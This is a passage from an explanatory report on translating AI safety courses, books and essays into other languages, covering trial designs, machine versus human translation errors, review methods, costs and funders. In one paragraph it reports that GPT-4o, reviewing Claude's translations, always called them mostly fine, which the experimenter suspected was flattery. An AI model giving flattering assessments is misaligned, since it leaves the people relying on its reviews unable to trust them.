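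The organizers could run the trial in Brazil, starting with a short self-study course. They would advertise the course in Portuguese and ask applicants how well they read English. Those who can't read it at all would get the Portuguese readings, and the organizers should report how many there are, because these people can take part only with a translation. Everyone else would be randomly assigned to English or Portuguese readings. Both groups would get the same emails and deadlines, and the quiz would show each question in both languages so that neither group had an advantage.

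People with the English readings should be allowed to use machine translation, as the Rio group did in 2023. Anyone can now do this in a browser for free. A funder needs to know whether a prepared translation is better than what readers can already get for themselves, and forbidding machine translation would only show how the Portuguese texts compare with unaided English. The organizers could ask people in both groups afterwards how often they used a translation tool.

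Some participants will want to change language, as some did in the Swedish trial. The Brazilian organizers could let people switch but still count them in the group they were assigned to. Otherwise, if the most determined students moved from English to Portuguese, the Portuguese texts would look more effective than they are.

A trial like this needs more people than most local groups have. The organizers would need about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in dropout as large as Sweden's. If translation cut dropout only from 50% to 45%, they would need nearly 1,600 in each. The 12 regular members in Rio were too few to settle the question. With six people reading in each language, the Swedish dropout rates would mean about four dropouts in English and three in Portuguese, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

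A course with weekly discussions would be harder to test. People in the same discussion group would share their texts, so the organizers would have to assign whole groups to read in one language or the other and hold all the discussions in Portuguese. They would also need more participants, perhaps a third more with groups of eight, because a facilitator can affect whether a whole group stays in the course. BlueDot could probably run such a test across several countries, but a student society couldn't.

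The organizers should decide in advance which results matter most. I would choose completion and a test of understanding at the end of the course, and a survey six months later. The survey would ask whether people had read anything further, in which language, and whether they had joined another course or group. If the Portuguese readers finished more often but were no more likely to read further or join another course or group, the translation would have done little for recruitment, though it might still be useful for officials or voters.

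A separate test could measure how many new people a translation attracts. Organizers could randomly divide 30 Brazilian cities of similar size into three sets of ten. They would run advertisements linking to a Portuguese course page in one set and the same advertisements linking to the English page in another. The third set would get no advertisements, so sign-ups there would show how many people find the course anyway. The difference in sign-ups between the two sets with advertisements would show what the translation adds when the promotion is the same.

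Brazil would be a convenient place to start because Marques has already translated two whole curricula into Portuguese. The organizers would need to choose a few current readings and check the translations against the latest English versions, which should take much less time than translating a new course.

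## Human translators, machine translation and quality

A web browser can now translate almost any page on AI safety for free in a few seconds. Some people conclude that the field should publish machine translations of all its material. Others think an organization shouldn't put its name to a text nobody on its staff can read. Both sides accept that machine translations contain errors, but they disagree about how much these matter.

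### The case for translating everything by machine

Two contributors to LessWrong argued for machine translation in 2025. One, who had run the trial in which Claude translated "alignment" into Russian as "levelling", pointed out that many countries could influence how AI develops. The European Union passes major laws on it, companies on several continents supply parts of the chip industry, and the United Nations can at least object. People in those places may also be especially alarmed by risks they had no part in creating. If a language model translates well enough, one person could publish a text like AI 2027 in every major language on the day it comes out.

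The other contributor wanted to translate the best articles on alignment and asked about pitfalls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed a pretty good translator. It was too literal by default and left perhaps one word in a thousand in English, but better instructions mostly solved this. A colleague fluent in Dutch found some problems in a test translation but thought it was basically fine.

Their best argument is that most people outside the English-speaking world now depend on local journalists and intellectuals to decide which foreign ideas deserve attention, and then usually get a summary. A clumsy translation of AI 2027 may still be closer to the original than an article headlined "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" Most readers also need only the main argument. A few awkward sentences hardly matter if a Polish voter learns why some researchers think companies could lose control of their AI systems.

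A commenter objected that even native English speakers ignore or misunderstand warnings about subtle points, and that translation tends to garble such points. This is a bigger problem for a young researcher trying to understand an alignment proposal than for a voter, but the researcher is also more likely to be able to check the English original.

A published machine translation has several advantages over one made by the reader's browser. People can find it by searching in their own language, and a study group can discuss a fixed text. The publisher can also use a better model and a glossary. These advantages depend on somebody choosing the terms well.

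### MIRI's call for translators

In 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advertised for people to translate the book's online supplements into Italian, Spanish, Dutch, Korean, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. It wanted professional translators, or fluent speakers to act as second readers. Foreign publishers were handling the translation of the book itself.

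A commenter replying on MIRI's behalf under the advertisement rejected the idea that language models could do the translation alone. The commenter said that translating nuanced material accurately is a subtle skill, and that MIRI didn't want to send thousands of people to hundreds of pages it couldn't be sure it agreed with. MIRI had no objection to professionals using language models to work faster, but it wanted several skilled people to read both the original and the translation. Many volunteers who would have relied entirely on a model couldn't meet that standard.

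This reply is mainly about responsibility. A reader who uses her browser's translate button knows that the machine may have caused an odd sentence, but if the book's official site published the same sentence, she would reasonably take it as the authors' own view.

Spot checks wouldn't give MIRI the assurance it wanted. Suppose a supplement has 2,000 paragraphs and the machine translation reverses the meaning of two of them. A reviewer who checks 100 paragraphs at random has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of them. To be sure of catching both, a reviewer has to read everything. For an unofficial translation with a warning at the top, two bad paragraphs might be acceptable.

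MIRI's standard leaves some readers without translated supplements. MIRI warned from the start that the supplements might be late in some languages and never appear in others, and it gave Dutch and Bulgarian lower priority. Publishers wouldn't put a QR code leading to an English website in a foreign edition, so readers of the Korean edition may never learn that the supplements exist.

The book has been translated faster than the supplements. In March 2026, MIRI (2026) announced that the book was available in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. By the end of June, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), readers could also buy it in Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. MIRI didn't mention a translated supplement in either update.

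The only confirmed translation on the book's website is MIRI's Russian press kit page, *Пресс-кит*. Its headings, author biographies and licence are in Russian, but all 16 endorsements are still in English, and Nate Soares's name appears first in Latin letters and then in Cyrillic. The page translates "alignment" as *soglasovanie*, rather than the word for levelling that Claude had picked. It is unconfirmed whether a person or a machine produced the first draft.

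No translation of the supplement chapters has been confirmed in any language, although Tlön seemed to be preparing some in February 2026. The English supplements have a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and longer discussions. A partial translation could still be useful, since MIRI explains in *Resources for Introduction* that the supplements aren't meant to be read from end to end. A team could translate the 20 questions that readers ask most, with their answers, have two people check the translations, and publish them while it works on the rest.

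### One essay in 17 languages

The LessWrong trial with Claude gives some idea of what happens without second readers like MIRI's. The experimenter used Claude to translate *Keep the Future Human*, a fairly long, jargon-heavy essay about preventing artificial general intelligence, into 17 languages, ranging from Mandarin and Korean to Danish and Latvian. The experimenter chose the languages roughly by whether they were spoken in countries that help make computer chips, would sit on the UN Security Council in 2026, or spend the most on defense within NATO.

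The experimenter copied the essay from its website as plain text and used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to write a program that sent it to Claude Sonnet 4 chapter by chapter and joined the translated chapters into one document. Claude also produced a glossary of important terms for each language. The experimenter spoke fluent Dutch, so they adjusted the instructions to improve the Dutch version and hoped that the other 16 would improve too. OpenAI's GPT-4o then reviewed every translation. Its reviews always included some suggested changes and described the text as mostly fine, which the experimenter suspected was flattery. The whole trial cost about $45.

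Several translations stopped before the end of a chapter. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some languages need many more tokens than others for the same passage. The experimenter had set a limit of about 16,000 tokens per chapter, and in those languages Claude reached it before finishing. Raising the limit or splitting the chapters would solve this, but someone has to notice the missing text first, and a reader without the English might think the chapter ended abruptly.

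The experimenter then asked friends for their opinions. A Polish reader thought the translation was pretty good overall and quite readable, apart from some strange phrases. For example, closing the gates "to AGI" was translated as "before AGI" in one place and "for AGI" in another. A French reader found the content intact but the style soulless, and expected to recognize it as machine translation in a blind test. A Greek reader said the literal meaning was accurate, but Claude had translated idioms word for word and no Greek person would write that way. The experimenter found the Dutch version clunky too.

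These comments are encouraging about accuracy, but they come from one friend per language, and the friends presumably all knew English. English speakers can often guess what a clumsy phrase was supposed to mean, perhaps without noticing. The experimenter reported no native reader's opinion for the other 13 languages.

Some errors were harder to fix than a missing page. The essay redefines AGI as *autonomous* general intelligence and explains it through three qualities whose initials spell the term: high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The initials still match in French (*autonomie*, *généralité*, *intelligence*). In Dutch, Claude translated "generality" as *algemene toepasbaarheid*, so the initials became A-A-I. In Polish, the word for generality starts with an O, so they became A-O-I, which the Polish reader found weird.

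Each Polish word was a reasonable translation, so a reviewer checking word by word might have found nothing wrong, but the definition no longer explained the term. A human translator could put the English words in brackets, or drop the wordplay and say that the author has redefined a familiar abbreviation. When the experimenter tried to translate the accompanying diagram into Dutch, both Claude and GPT-4o kept the G by using *generaliteit*, an unnatural word. Claude also put the labels in odd places, and GPT-4o's picture was attractive but had spelling mistakes. The experimenter gave up and left the diagrams in English.

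Claude made a different kind of error when it translated "alignment" into Polish as *wyrównanie*, which means making things level or equal. Poles use the word for settling accounts and for giving people equal opportunities. A newcomer who read about the *wyrównanie* of AI could conclude that the field is about fairness, a reading that is nearly always wrong but would make sense in many sentences.

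Polish speakers had found the word difficult too. Members of the Polish effective altruism community debated it at length and settled on *dostosowywanie*, roughly "making something suitable". The Polish Wikipedia used *zgodność*, closer to "compliance", and a Polish government document used a word for bringing up a child. Claude had listed *dostosowywanie* in its glossary as a second choice but never used it in the essay. If a glossary entry is wrong, the translation repeats the mistake throughout. A Polish speaker who knew the field could have corrected the entry in a few minutes before the translation started.

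### Tests of newer systems

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models probably do better. The experimenter put the translations and the program online, so anyone could run the same essay through a current model and see whether it still produces A-O-I and *wyrównanie*. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The tests from 2026 use other texts, and most rely on automatic scores.

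North Small Translate, a translation model from the AI company Cohere, can take a long text in a single request. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere joined two English documents into one of about 9,900 words and had several systems translate it into nine languages, including Czech, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic. Cohere's model came second to DeepL, a commercial translation service. This shows that systems can now translate a long essay without anyone splitting it up first. But Cohere was testing its own model on only one long document, and the scoring program marked 85 segments separately and averaged the results. The score might have barely changed if a system had started translating a key term differently halfway through.

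*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used a larger sample of 500 documents that a machine had translated from English into Spanish. Recent versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT graded them for meaning, fluency and completeness. The main faults were occasional literal translations of specialist terms and small amounts of missing text at the end. Both had appeared in the trial with Claude a year earlier, although they now seem less serious. No human graded the Spanish, so faults that language models tend to overlook could have gone unreported. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), which is about literary translation, also lists omissions from very long documents as a continuing weakness, citing research from 2025.

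Human graders can also miss inconsistencies within a document. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked ten professional translators to score English texts translated into Korean. Some translations came from a single system or translator. The researchers stitched others together from segments by different systems or translators, so names, tone and vocabulary could change from one paragraph to the next. The graders saw each document in full and scored it segment by segment. The single-source documents averaged 86.1 out of 100 and the stitched ones 86.9.

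The readers could tell the difference when asked. In a separate test, three people compared two versions of the same passage and correctly identified which read like the work of one consistent translator in 87% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the scoring method is at fault, because it has no place to record inconsistency.

The texts were news, social media posts and literature, so the result might differ for a course. But consistency matters more in a course, because a learner who sees "alignment" translated three ways may think these are three different ideas. The publisher of a translated curriculum therefore shouldn't rely much on a high average score, and would do better to ask a reviewer whether the text always uses the same word for the same thing.

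### Professionals, volunteers and the Czech *Precipice*

Open Philanthropy had an intern, Guille Costa, supervise a few professional translators and a few bilingual members of the effective altruism movement as they translated texts into Portuguese. Costa then judged the translations without knowing who had produced each one, and found the best work from each group about equally good.

Eli Rose warned that such a small sample, judged by one person, was weak evidence. It is also better evidence about the best translators than about typical ones. If only one volunteer in five is good enough, a project that accepts the first volunteer will usually get an inadequate translation, even though the best volunteer matches the best professional. Rose's program suggested trying out several professionals on short tasks, keeping the good ones and having one knowledgeable person review their work. This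 requires a reviewer who can recognize a good translation, as does using machine-translated drafts.

Anna Stadlerova, who translated Toby Ord's *The Precipice* into Czech, thinks a book needs a professional translator, though she admits that being one may bias her. When the publisher Argo offered her the job in 2020, she knew nothing about the study of existential risk. She managed the long scientific explanations by reading papers and asking people she knew. Her draft was weaker in the poetic passages, where a slightly imprecise adjective or verb sometimes revealed a superficial understanding. Jan Kulveit, a Czech alignment researcher at Oxford, helped her correct these.

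Someone who knows only the subject might have had the opposite problem. An editor at Argo told Stadlerova that a publisher can always correct factual slips in a translation, but can't rewrite a whole book in better style. Claude's French translation kept the content intact, but its style was soulless. A translation like that would probably satisfy Rose, who put accuracy before polish, but not Argo.

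The Czech edition took 20 months, from October 2020 to May 2022. Stadlerova finished her draft in about six months, and the experts' comments arrived about half a year later, in September 2021. A language editor then compared the translation with the English, which took until December. In Stadlerova's experience, even a very good translation gets ten or more suggested changes per page at this stage. After typesetting, a second language specialist looked for remaining errors, and three people read the book again before it went to the printer.

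Using machine translation to draft the book overnight would have saved at most six of the 20 months. The saving might have been smaller, because Stadlerova expected a good editor to change so much of a machine draft that translating from scratch would be easier. She wrote this in 2022, and it is probably less true of current models. The wait for experts would have been easier to shorten. She recommends that a local group approach a good publisher, let the publisher choose a professional translator, and have several people who know the field ready to answer questions during the translation.

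Her close reading also helped uncover errors in the English edition. She asked Ord about passages that looked wrong to her, and three of them were. A language model can flag doubtful claims too, but someone has to prompt it to do so and then follow up with the author.

Stadlerova regretted not keeping a glossary. She hadn't needed one for her own work, since she remembered her choices after months with the same text. She also worried that fixed equivalents would make her prose stiff. But after she finished, a member of the Czech effective altruism group asked how she had translated a term and assumed she had a list. Later translators could have used one for articles and courses, where consistency matters more than style.

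### What back-translation can detect

A team with no second reader can have another person or machine translate the text back into English, then compare the result with the original. A commenter on LessWrong suggested this as an easy test for Dutch translations.

Back-translation is good at finding missing passages, wrong numbers and a lost "not". If the English says that a safety test did not find deception and the back-translation says that it did, there is a mistake in the Dutch, the back-translation or both, so the team still has to check the Dutch.

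Back-translation is bad at finding a wrong term that has only one likely English equivalent. In an essay about AI, a machine will probably turn the Polish *wyrównanie* back into "alignment", so the error won't show in the English. Idioms translated word for word also tend to come back as the original English. If a good translator replaces an English idiom with a natural Greek one, the back-translation may be quite different from the original, so a team that relied only on comparing the two would prefer the worse translation.

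Fluent systems cause another problem because they correct errors in the text they translate. A model may translate a Polish sentence about closing the gates "before AGI" as the intended "to AGI". If the English essay was in its training data, the model may reproduce the original wording. The LessWrong commenter warned about this and proposed stricter tests, such as giving the translation to people who haven't heard that it is a translation and who know no English, so they can't use the English to make sense of a bad sentence.

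The table compares three checks for the kinds of errors described above. The entries are estimates, since nobody has tested the checks against each other on AI safety texts.

| Error | Back-translation | Comparison with the English by a bilingual reviewer | Reader who knows no English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter stops early | Finds it | Finds it | May notice an abrupt ending |
| AGI explained as A-O-I | May hide it | Finds it if the reviewer looks at the initials | Notices that the letters don't match |
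| *Wyrównanie* for "alignment" | Usually misses it | Finds it if the reviewer knows the field | Reveals it if asked what the word means |
| Key term changes partway through | May hide it | Finds it if asked about consistency | May think there are two ideas |
| Idioms translated word for word | Usually misses them | Finds them | Finds them |
| Error in the English original | Misses it | Finds it if the reviewer knows the subject | Usually misses it |

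A reviewer who reads only the translation can't tell what is missing from it. So readers of projects such as Rose Reader would benefit from knowing whether human review means a line-by-line comparison with the original or a quick read for fluency.

### Checks for a digest, an explainer, a course and a book

A daily news digest has to come out before anyone can review it in full, and most of its errors matter for only a day or two. For a one-person project like Horizonte IA, a program can compare the names, dates and figures in each story with the source, and the editor can read the headlines and lead story. Every item should link to the original. Once a week, a fluent reader who knows the field could check one issue carefully and add corrections for any mistranslated terms to the glossary, so the same mistakes don't recur.

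A public explainer stays online for years, and many of its readers will see nothing else on the subject. A machine can translate the first draft, but a bilingual person who understands AI safety should compare all of it with the English. Then three or four people who don't read English should read the translation and explain the main argument in their own words. They should also say what they think the key terms mean, which would reveal misunderstandings such as a Polish reader thinking a term refers to equality. If an AI voice will narrate the text, as on most of Tlön's site, somebody needs to check the recording by listening to it.

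For a technical course, the team should agree on the glossary before translating anything and search every week's readings for each term afterwards. Inventing a local word for every term can make the course easier to read, but learners will need the English terms to search for further reading, so it helps to print each one in brackets the first time it comes up. Someone who hasn't seen the English course should take the quizzes using only the translated readings. If she gets a question wrong, the team can find out whether she misunderstood the idea or the translation made two answers look correct. Facilitators will find more problems in the first few sessions and should write them down for whoever prepares the next version.

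Most of the Czech procedure is worth following for a book: a professional translator, a language editor, experts who answer questions during the work, and at least two knowledgeable people who read the final text before it goes to print. It is less clear whether the translator should start from a machine draft. A publisher could test this by having her translate one chapter from scratch, edit a machine draft of another chapter of similar difficulty, and record the hours each takes. Readers who don't know how each chapter was produced could then say which one they would rather continue. Stadlerova asked for a similar experiment in 2022, with ordinary readers and two versions of the same book.

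## What localization costs and who pays

Marques published a budget before he began translating BlueDot's alignment course into Portuguese. The course had about 176,920 words. ProZ, a website for professional translators, listed a standard rate of $0.09 a word for English into Portuguese and a minimum of $0.07, but he saw many experienced Brazilian translators charging $0.06 and used that as his lower figure. He planned to correct machine drafts, which he priced at 70% of the full rate, or $0.04 to $0.06 a word after rounding. He expected the work to take two to three months.

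The table applies his rates to the whole course. It also shows the rate Jose Oliveira used in *Translations the Portuguese experience* to value his team's volunteer work, and the amount Marques eventually received.

| Method | Price per word | Cost of the course |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editing, Brazilian rates | $0.04–0.06 | $7,100–10,600 |
| Full human translation, Brazilian rates | $0.06–0.09 | $10,600–15,900 |
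| Full human translation, Oliveira's rate | €0.13 | €23,000 |
| Post-editing, as funded | $0.017 | $3,000 |

The two Brazilian ranges meet at $10,600 because an expensive translator who corrects a machine draft costs about as much as a cheap one who starts from the English. Post-editing saves 30% with any given translator, and hiring the $0.06 translator instead of the $0.09 one saves 33%, so for a team on a small budget the choice of translator matters about as much as the choice of method. Oliveira's rate suggests that a budget based on Brazilian rates may be much too low for Europe.

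Machine translation alone costs almost nothing. *Translating everything with LLMs* reports spending roughly $45 to put one essay into 17 languages, or $2.65 a language. That included writing the program but not professional review. At the same rate, a text 20 times as long would cost about $53 a language.

A proper check would cost far more than the translation. A bilingual reviewer who compared Marques's course with the English at 2,000 words an hour, for $25 an hour, would need 88 hours and charge about $2,200. The speed and the hourly rate are both guesses, and the speed assumes a draft with few errors. If rewriting sentences slowed her to 625 words an hour, the work would cost $0.04 a word, which is Marques's lower rate for post-editing. Better machine translation therefore saves money mainly by reducing the time a person spends correcting it.

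### What the price per word leaves out

Someone has to ask for permission to translate and republish each piece, which takes time. Marques's course had 64 pieces, so if finding the author, writing and following up took half an hour for each, permissions would take 32 hours. That is nearly a week of work that a per-word translation rate doesn't cover. Oliveira's team had mostly published without asking. When they looked into getting permission, they found that people and organizations often refused or took too long to answer. Giving What We Can replied promptly, but Vox doesn't let individuals translate and republish its articles. This may be why EA Italy's course links to the English version of its Vox reading.

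Oliveira suggested that one full-time coordinator could record which texts anyone may translate, which need a separate request and which may not be translated. Each author would then answer once instead of once per language. For 64 pieces and ten languages, this would cut the time spent on requests from 320 hours to 32, if the authors agreed to a general permission.

Video and images also take longer than their word counts suggest. Marques did most of the subtitles by hand because the English originals were badly put together and machine drafts were hard to correct. He was still finishing the images for the final chapters after the text was online. Nobody has published a price for dubbing an AI safety course, but a book grant gives some idea of what translation with audio and distribution costs. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effektiv Spenden — German Translation of The Life You Can Save*,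 Open Philanthropy gave €26,000 for a German edition of Peter Singer's book about poverty and its distribution as a free ebook and audiobook. That is more than twice Marques's highest estimate for a whole course.

Updates cost money every year. In the earlier invented example, an eight-week course replaces 40% of its readings annually. Post-editing the new ones would cost between $2,800 and $4,200 a year at Marques's rates, and after three years the updates would have cost more than the first translation. Volunteers may not make these updates. Volunteers have translated articles by 80,000 Hours, which warns that some translations may not match the current English because it updates its core content often.

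Facilitators are another recurring cost. A facilitator who spends three hours a week on an eight-week course, including preparation, works 24 hours. At $20 an hour, which is again a guess, that comes to $480 per group. After 15 to 23 groups, an organizer would have spent more on facilitators than on post-editing the course. Many groups reduce this cost by using volunteers.

Promotion may be the most neglected cost. *Translations in Brazil* reports that a set of Portuguese translations attracted less attention than the writer had hoped. It concludes that buying advertisements is probably a more effective way to get measurable traffic than posting new texts, unless the translation supports a larger project such as a university course. The writer planned a separate budget for advertising. Similarly, Oliveira's site received about 25,000 views a year, but new posts often got less than a tenth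 as many views as older ones.

The translation cost per learner depends much more on attendance than on the rate per word. A course that cost $7,100 to $10,600 to translate works out to $590 to $885 per person if only one group of 12 uses it, and $14 to $21 if 500 people do. Adding a second group of 12 would halve the cost per person without cutting the translator's pay.

### What Open Philanthropy spent

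Open Philanthropy first advertised for translators in August 2022, asking for as little as five hours a week. It raised the minimum to 20 hours in March 2023 and closed the scheme to part-time applicants on 7 November 2023. By then it had made around 40 grants worth about $950,000 in total. The average grant, about $24,000, would pay for post-editing two or three courses as long as Marques's.

Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its own team had limited capacity. It now wanted to fund people who would work full-time for at least half a year, set up an organization, and hire and vet translators, rather than people who would do most of the translating themselves. This made sense for a funder with little staff time, since one manager can oversee several languages or translators. But it excluded bilingual people with day jobs, whom the original advertisement had been meant to attract.

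The total on Open Philanthropy's page for translation grants kept growing. It was $1,328,215 in an undated version published by Good Ventures, $1,545,047 in March 2024, and about $1,766,000 by April 2025. The only new name in the last version is Effective Altruism Việt Nam, so some or all of the extra $221,000 may have gone to Vietnamese translations.

The $950,000 is very probably part of the $1,766,000, so adding the two would almost certainly count the same grants twice. Open Philanthropy doesn't say this outright, but the page gives a running total rather than a figure for one year, and it links to a call for applications as the source of the grants. The recipients also include individuals translating into 13 languages, which fits the part-time scheme. If the larger sum does include the smaller one, about $816,000 went to other translation grants.

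Good Ventures lists a $653,072 grant to Tlön for translation and distribution. This seems to be separate from the funding on the other page, which doesn't name Tlön among its recipients. The two entries total about $2.4 million.

Tlön's grant comes to about a dollar for each of the 650,000 Spanish words it had online at launch. Post-editing that many words at Marques's rates would cost $26,000 to $39,000. The comparison is unfair to Tlön, because its grant also covered distribution, and Tlön has built software, recorded audio and added four more languages. It is also unconfirmed how much of the grant Tlön had spent by the launch, or whether it had other income. But the size of the gap suggests that a funder who wants a maintained library with citations and audio should expect to pay many times the translators' fees.

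Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* describes the largest sum, a two-year contract for €2,413,800 ($2,649,936 at the time). Kurzgesagt was to make new videos relevant to effective altruism and humanity's long-term future, and also intended to translate existing videos into several languages. The contract is bigger than all the text grants combined, but it is also the hardest to classify, because the subjects weren't limited to AI and Open Philanthropy gives no figure for the translation alone, which may have been a small part of the total. Open Philanthropy says it doesn't usually publish contracts of this kind, so it may have paid for other translations that aren't on any public list.

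None of these totals shows how much the funder spent on AI safety. The coordination spreadsheet that Rose started lists just under 80 texts, 11 of them in the section on AI. If spending followed that proportion, a rough estimate is that $250,000 of the $1,766,000 went to AI texts. The real share could easily be higher, because the spreadsheet counts a whole alignment curriculum as one entry, the same as a short essay.

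Some of the work may also never have reached readers. Four of the spreadsheet's 11 AI entries have a finished translation marked as unpublished, including one of an essay on superintelligence from the popular blog Wait But Why. The translators may have published some of them since, and it is unconfirmed whether Open Philanthropy paid for all four. Still, an unpublished translation costs nearly as much as a published one and helps nobody. Funders could easily discourage this by paying the last part of each grant on publication.

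### Projects too small for a large funder

Marques was one of the translators who didn't get money from Open Philanthropy's scheme. He applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. It turned him down but suggested he try Manifund. He also applied to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, but had finished about 85% of the course and still had no answer.

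Marques's Manifund record lists one $3,000 donation for the course and one withdrawal of the same amount. The donation was 28% to 42% of his budget. If the work took the two to three months he expected, he earned $1,000 to $1,500 a month. One reader wrote that he had made a small donation afterwards as a thank-you, but the record doesn't list it separately.

Renan Araujo could approve the grant because it took him so little work. Marques had contacted him, so he spent almost no time finding the project. He hadn't read any of Marques's translations, and relied on Marques's earlier work and a good impression of him. This is a weaker check than Open Philanthropy's paid translation test, but a thorough check could easily have cost a large part of the $3,000 grant.

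Staff time is still scarce at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is at least $15,000 an hour. At that rate, a grantmaker could spend about an hour and a half on a translation grant of average size, and 12 minutes on Marques's. The estimate may be high because the post is meant to attract applicants, but even at a third of that figure, small translation grants would be a poor use of a grantmaker's time.

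A large funder could solve this by giving people like Araujo a translation budget, without hiring anyone. With $100,000, a few bilingual reviewers in different regions could pay for nine courses at Marques's highest estimate, or fewer courses with proper checks and advertising. They would make some bad choices, but they could judge the translations themselves, whereas a grantmaker in San Francisco would usually have to ask someone else.

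Other small projects avoid the problem by not needing money. Oliveira's Portuguese team translated almost 400 posts in seven years, work he valued at about $64,000, not counting the *EA Handbook* or most of the revision. Open Philanthropy approached the team about funding, but the members unanimously decided they didn't need it because they wanted to continue as volunteers. They could choose their own texts and keep publishing regardless of what a funder did. By 2022, though, the team had shrunk from seven translators to two, so a project without a funder can still depend on very few people.

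### Young translators and regional journalists

International bodies have translated courses through partnerships. UNITAR (2023), the United Nations training institute, announced 20 new translations of *Defending Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a short online course that already existed in five languages. UNITAR, UNESCO and SALTO, a European youth organization, ran the project together and invited young people to translate the course into their native languages. UNITAR doesn't say what the project cost or whether it paid the translators.

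If the translators were volunteers, this was probably a very cheap way to reach 25 languages. The method suits a short course, which one student can translate in her spare time and another can check. It would be harder to use for the alignment curriculum, because few students would translate 177,000 words for free and the person checking them would have to know the technical terms. The organizers would also need to recruit volunteers again whenever the course changed.

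The Pulitzer Center, an American organization that supports journalism, took a more expensive route. In March 2026, it released its AI curriculum for journalists in Spanish and Portuguese, with French and Indonesian versions planned for later in the year (Pulitzer Center, 2026). It had already held sessions in seven languages, but its AI editor, Joanna Kao, said it had always wanted a version that put those languages first. The coaches adapted the material to the region. Tatiana Dias, an editor at Intercept Brasil who has investigated the low pay of Brazilian workers who train AI models, teaches in Portuguese. Fabiola Torres and Jason Martinez, who reported on AI in Peru's welfare system, lead the Spanish version.

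The Pulitzer Center doesn't publish the cost of its AI curriculum. It names the MacArthur and Ford Foundations and the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab among its supporters, none of which mainly funds AI safety. The curriculum covers how AI systems work and how to hold powerful people and institutions to account, so it isn't a substitute for an introduction to alignment. But it shows that foundations outside AI safety will support regional teachers, and a team translating an AI governance course could reasonably approach them.

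### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving still has programs whose written terms could cover translation. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, one of its calls for applications covers "capacity-building" on risks from advanced AI, which includes helping people find work in the field and contributing to public discourse. A Turkish explainer could fit that description. The Depression Center's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk, Effective Altruism*, a repost of another Coefficient Giving call, says that these two programs replaced the funder's 2021 call for outreach projects, and that projects that fit neither can use a general application. It is unconfirmed whether Coefficient Giving has made a new translation grant through any of these routes in 2026.

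The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, runs a Digital Media Accelerator, which Granted AI lists alongside the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. A video maker working in Portuguese might be a good candidate for the accelerator, but whether it pays for translation is unconfirmed. The Institute has helped more cheaply by linking to Marques's Portuguese version of its 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in large AI experiments. The link brought him readers he would have struggled to find himself. Any organization with a popular English page can add a link to a translation in a few minutes.

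Public bodies pay for some of this work, but usually for courses on using or regulating AI. In July 2026, for example, Cetic.br released a Portuguese version of the UNESCO and Oxford course for civil servants. A ministry would probably rather fund a course that helps its own staff than one about whether AI might escape human control. A translator could make a stronger funding application by offering officials only the governance weeks of a course, with local law added.

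Books can also pay for translation through sales. Foreign publishers are bringing out *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in several languages this year, and they don't need to persuade a charity to fund each one. But they need to expect enough sales, which favors famous authors and large markets. A free course has no sales income, so it will usually need a grant, a university or volunteers.

### How one funder affects the choice of languages and texts

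Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would probably suggest particular texts and offer to pay for translating them. Translators then don't have to guess what the funder wants, and a shared list makes it less likely that two people translate the same essay. But a translator who thinks her readers need different texts has to persuade the funder or work without pay.

The grants reflect the funder's preferences. Of the 13 languages that Rose named in 2022, all except Polish appear among the grants listed in April 2025. Two commenters on his advertisement had asked about languages missing from it. One mentioned Hindi, which later received a grant. The other thought Mandarin would be useful because Chinese readers might reduce the risk of an AI race, but it isn't on the list. Caution about the political risk in China may explain its absence.

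Which languages received grants also depended on who applied. Norwegian and Serbian received grants although neither was among the 13. Vietnamese was one of Rose's three priorities in March 2023, but a year later the grants page named no Vietnamese recipient. An English advertisement on the EA Forum mostly reaches people already in the movement, and countries with active groups can respond faster. This may be why Norwegian, which has about five million speakers who mostly read English well, received a grant, while none is listed for Indonesian, which has around 200 million speakers.

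UNITAR's method produced a different list. Its 20 new languages include Albanian, Kazakh, Montenegrin and Estonian, but not Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese. Estonian has about a million speakers, far below Open Philanthropy's usual minimum of five million. Inviting young people through a European partner probably favored European languages, just as advertising on the EA Forum favored places with effective altruists. A funder that wants to reach a new place has to look for translators there before it can compare applications.

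Which texts are translated matters as much for a newcomer. Rose's list has far more on effective altruism and careers than on AI. Tlön has finished Spanish introductions to longtermism and utilitarianism, but its translations of AI 2027 were still in preparation in February 2026. A reader who comes to AI safety through these collections may think she has to accept a moral philosophy first, although many people worry about AI for other reasons. A Brazilian journalist who takes the Pulitzer Center's course will start with reporting on how AI affects workers and citizens, and may hear little about losing control of advanced systems.

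A local team can depend less on any one funder by asking different funders to pay for different parts of the course. A university might pay the lecturer who leads the discussions, a foundation interested in journalism or human rights might pay for the weeks on law, and an AI safety funder could pay for the technical readings. The extra applications and reports could take up much of a two-person team's time. Splitting the funding would be worth doing mainly for a course the team expects to run for several years, because if one funder withdrew, the course would lose a few weeks of material instead of ending.
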